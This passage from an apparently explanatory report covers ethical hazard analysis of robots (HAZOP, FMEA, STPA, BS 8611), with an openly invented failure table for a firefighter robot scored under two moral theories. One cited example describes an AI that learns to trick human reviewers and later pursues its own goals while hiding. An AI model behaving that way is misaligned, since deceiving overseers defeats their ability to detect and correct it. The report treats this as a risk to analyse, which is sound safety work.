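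The team can list only failures that somebody thinks of. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which chemical engineers developed in the 1960s, makes the search more systematic. The team applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "other than", "early" and "late" to each quantity or step in the design. For the firefighter robot, one quantity is the number of residents in the left room. "Less" suggests that some are out, and "more" suggests visitors who are not on the register. Applying "more" to the robot's list of options might lead the team to add a terrible option and discover that it changes the robot's choice between the others. The guide words raise questions without showing which answers are likely, and a long design produces many questions.

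In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts examine how each part of a system could fail. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) warns that FMEA depends on experts' judgement and cannot detect complex ethical failures of a whole system. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) focuses on those failures. Analysts define the losses they want to prevent, diagram who controls what and what feedback they get, and identify when a missing, wrong or mistimed control action could cause a loss.

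Suppose the firefighter robot radios "right room under control", and the crew outside assumes it has checked the whole corridor. They search another floor first, and the residents in the left room die. The robot, the radio and the crew all worked as intended, so an FMEA of the robot might miss the problem. An STPA diagram includes the crew and could show that they get no feedback about rooms the robot did not enter.

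### Adapting hazard analysis to ethics

British Standard BS 8611 extended this kind of analysis from physical to ethical harm. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, in *Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots*, describe its 2016 edition as almost certainly the world's first explicitly ethical standard in robotics. That edition listed 20 ethical hazards, including deception, addiction, loss of trust and infringement of privacy. The current edition, BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2023), gives guidance on identifying potential ethical harm and controlling a robot's design throughout its life.

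Winfield and colleagues tried the method on an imaginary robot teddy bear with cameras, a chatbot and a childminding mode that lets parents watch their child remotely. They rated each risk high, medium or low and proposed a remedy. They rated the risk that parents would rely too much on the childminding mode as high, and recommended removing the mode. They also rated the risk from weak security as high, but the risk that a child would believe the bear had feelings for her as medium.

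Someone who thinks that deceiving a child is a serious wrong in itself might well have put it higher. The 2016 standard defined an ethical harm as anything likely to damage people's psychological well-being or the well-being of society and the environment. That definition suits a theory concerned with well-being, but fits less easily with the view that secretly messaging the woman's nurse wrongs the woman even if she never finds out and is no worse off.

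Other adaptations replace physical accidents with different losses. *E-LENS* (2025) applies STPA to losses that the people involved find unacceptable, such as loss of fairness or reputation. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), participants helped map how public bodies govern their algorithms, and safety engineers then used the maps for a full STPA. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies FMEA to advanced AI. In its example, training rewards a system for tricking human reviewers, and the system later takes harmful actions to pursue its own goals. Detection is extremely unlikely because hiding is part of the failure, so a team also has little evidence for scoring how often it occurs.

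Some evidence suggests that people find these methods useful. Rismani and colleagues introduced FMEA and STPA to 30 practitioners at six companies and recorded their first reactions. They concluded that both methods could give ethical risk assessment a helpful structure but would be difficult to fit into a fast-moving industry. In *Ethical assessment of a hospital disinfection robot*, McGinn, Scott and colleagues (2023) used BS 8611 on a real robot in a radiology department. They had already derived 8 protective measures using a different tool, the ethics canvas. Using BS 8611, they identified 9 risks with a high likelihood and derived 8 more measures from them.

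The most thorough recent trial concerned fairness in hiring. In *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*, Broccia, Lelii and colleagues (2026) adapted an early-stage form of hazard analysis, discussed it with two focus groups and then applied it at a machinery company and a public university. They found hazards in up to 27% of the steps and other elements of the hiring process. Staff confirmed that the hazards were relevant and thought most of the remedies appropriate, but said local circumstances might prevent some of them.

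All of this evidence comes from interviews and case studies. None of the studies compares teams that used a method with similar teams that did not, or follows a system long enough to find out whether the predicted harms happened and which harms the team missed. Staff can confirm that a listed hazard is relevant, but noticing a missing one is much harder.

### A failure table for the firefighter robot

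The analysis below is an illustration made for this report, and all its scores are invented. It uses the firefighter robot that maximises expected choiceworthiness, with a credence of 0.99 in utilitarianism and 0.01 in deontology. The row on the empty permitted set is about a hypothetical version of the robot with strict rules added.

| Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Detection | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
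| Wrong facts | Smoke makes a heap of bedding in the right room look like a person | The robot goes right and saves nobody, while residents may die on the left | Hard during a fire | Check the shape for body heat before scoring the room |
| Late answer | The robot compares too many plans | The fire cuts off both rooms before it moves | Easy, with a timer in tests | Set a deadline and a default choice |
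| Omitted party | Two visitors have collapsed in a storeroom missing from the robot's map | The robot saves one person when it could have saved two | Very hard, since the robot's records contain no trace of them | Search for people as well as using the map and register |
| Dominant theory | Deontology's scores are thousands of times larger than utilitarianism's | The robot goes right, against the theory with 99% of the credence | Fairly easy, by running the decision again without deontology | Limit each theory's influence |
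| Empty permitted set | One rule forbids leaving the collapsed person and another forbids leaving the residents | The robot stops in the hallway and saves nobody | Fairly easy, with a model checker | Specify which rule gives way |

The team now has to score the rows. Occurrence is hard to estimate for a new machine. Cave and colleagues point out that machines can fail where people usually would not, so records of human mistakes are a poor guide. They add that small, systematic errors can become very serious when the same system is used everywhere. Still, people with different moral theories could in principle agree on how often a failure happens and how hard it is to notice.

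They are unlikely to agree on severity. Suppose a utilitarian gives 4 points for each expected life lost relative to the robot's best option. The robot can expect to save two people by going left, so saving nobody scores 8. Going right and saving one person scores 4, and so does saving one person when there are two in the storeroom.

A deontologist with the view in the example, that rescuing someone in immediate danger is close to an absolute duty, scores the rows differently. Abandoning the collapsed person to stand in the hallway or finish a calculation gets 10. Overlooking the two visitors gets 7, because they had the same claim to rescue as the person the robot saved. Mistaking bedding for a person gets only 2, because the robot was trying to do its duty and did not abandon anyone it knew to be in immediate danger. The "dominant theory" row gets 1, the lowest possible score, because the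 robot did what it should have done.

| Failure mode | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Utilitarian severity | Utilitarian priority | Deontological severity | Deontological priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong facts | 6 | 7 | 8 | 336 | 2 | 84 |
| Omitted party | 4 | 10 | 4 | 160 | 7 | 280 |
| Dominant theory | 9 | 3 | 4 | 108 | 1 | 27 |
| Late answer | 4 | 2 | 8 | 64 | 10 | 80 |
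| Empty permitted set | 2 | 3 | 8 | 48 | 10 | 60 |

The utilitarian would fix wrong facts first, while the deontologist would start with omitted people. The dominant theory ranks third for the utilitarian and last for the deontologist. They would also disagree about its remedy, because limiting deontology's influence would send the robot left and leave the collapsed person to die. The deontologist would give that outcome a severity score of 10, and with the same occurrence and detection scores, its priority would be 270. Utilitarian engineers who made this change would therefore repair one fault but create another that the deontologist would rank second in the table.

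Multiplying the scores is not morally neutral either. It can rank a rare or easily noticed catastrophe below a frequent nuisance, which is close to how a consequentialist treats risk. Someone who thinks that certain wrongs should come first, however rare, would sort the rows by severity before looking at the other columns. The deontologist's list would then start with the late answer and the empty permitted set, which rank third and fourth by the product.

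### One score or several

Most teams settle such differences by discussion. In the method that Broccia and colleagues tested, the analysts talk until they agree on how serious each hazard is. The lowest level on their scale is for differences in treatment that are intentional, justified and raise no fairness concerns. But people may disagree about whether a difference is justified. If a team of similar engineers quickly agrees that it is, the table will list a minor hazard, and later readers won't know that the rating was open to dispute.

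Averaging the severities by credence would again require a common scale, and with credences of 0.99 and 0.01 the ranking would be almost identical to the utilitarian one.

A team could instead report a range for each row, such as 84 to 336 for wrong facts and 27 to 108 for the dominant theory. Ranges show the disagreement but can also exaggerate it. These two overlap, which suggests that their order is in doubt, yet wrong facts rank higher under both theories. It's better to keep each theory's score and compare the rows one theory at a time. The two theories then agree on the order of seven of the ten pairs of rows. They disagree only about whether wrong facts come before omitted people, and whether the dominant theory comes before a late answer or an empty permitted set.

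On these figures, the team can start with the sensors and the search for missing people, because both theories rank those two problems highest. It can spend money on them without deciding which theory is right. But small changes in the scores can break this agreement. If late answers were slightly more common, with an occurrence score of 5 instead of 4, their deontological priority would rise to 100, above that of wrong facts. The team should therefore vary the factual scores as well as the moral ones before relying on an order. Adding more theories would probably also leave fewer pairs of problems that all the theories rank in the same order.

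A team can publish a separate ranking for each moral theory without settling whether a single correct ranking exists, though some people will object that it should work out which one is correct. According to Cave and colleagues, people who believe in a single ultimate value think that all possible acts can in principle be placed in one order, while those who believe in several values tend to think that some conflicts between them have no resolution. The team still has to choose which theories to include, and it may leave out one held by the people affected by the machine's decisions.

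STPA avoids part of the problem because it doesn't require a severity score. A team can list "someone dies whom the robot could have saved" and "the robot abandons a person it knows to be in danger" as two losses, and look for ways to prevent both. This works well when one change reduces both risks, as a better heat sensor would. But when the robot has time for only one room, preventing one loss can cause the other, and someone still has to decide which matters more.
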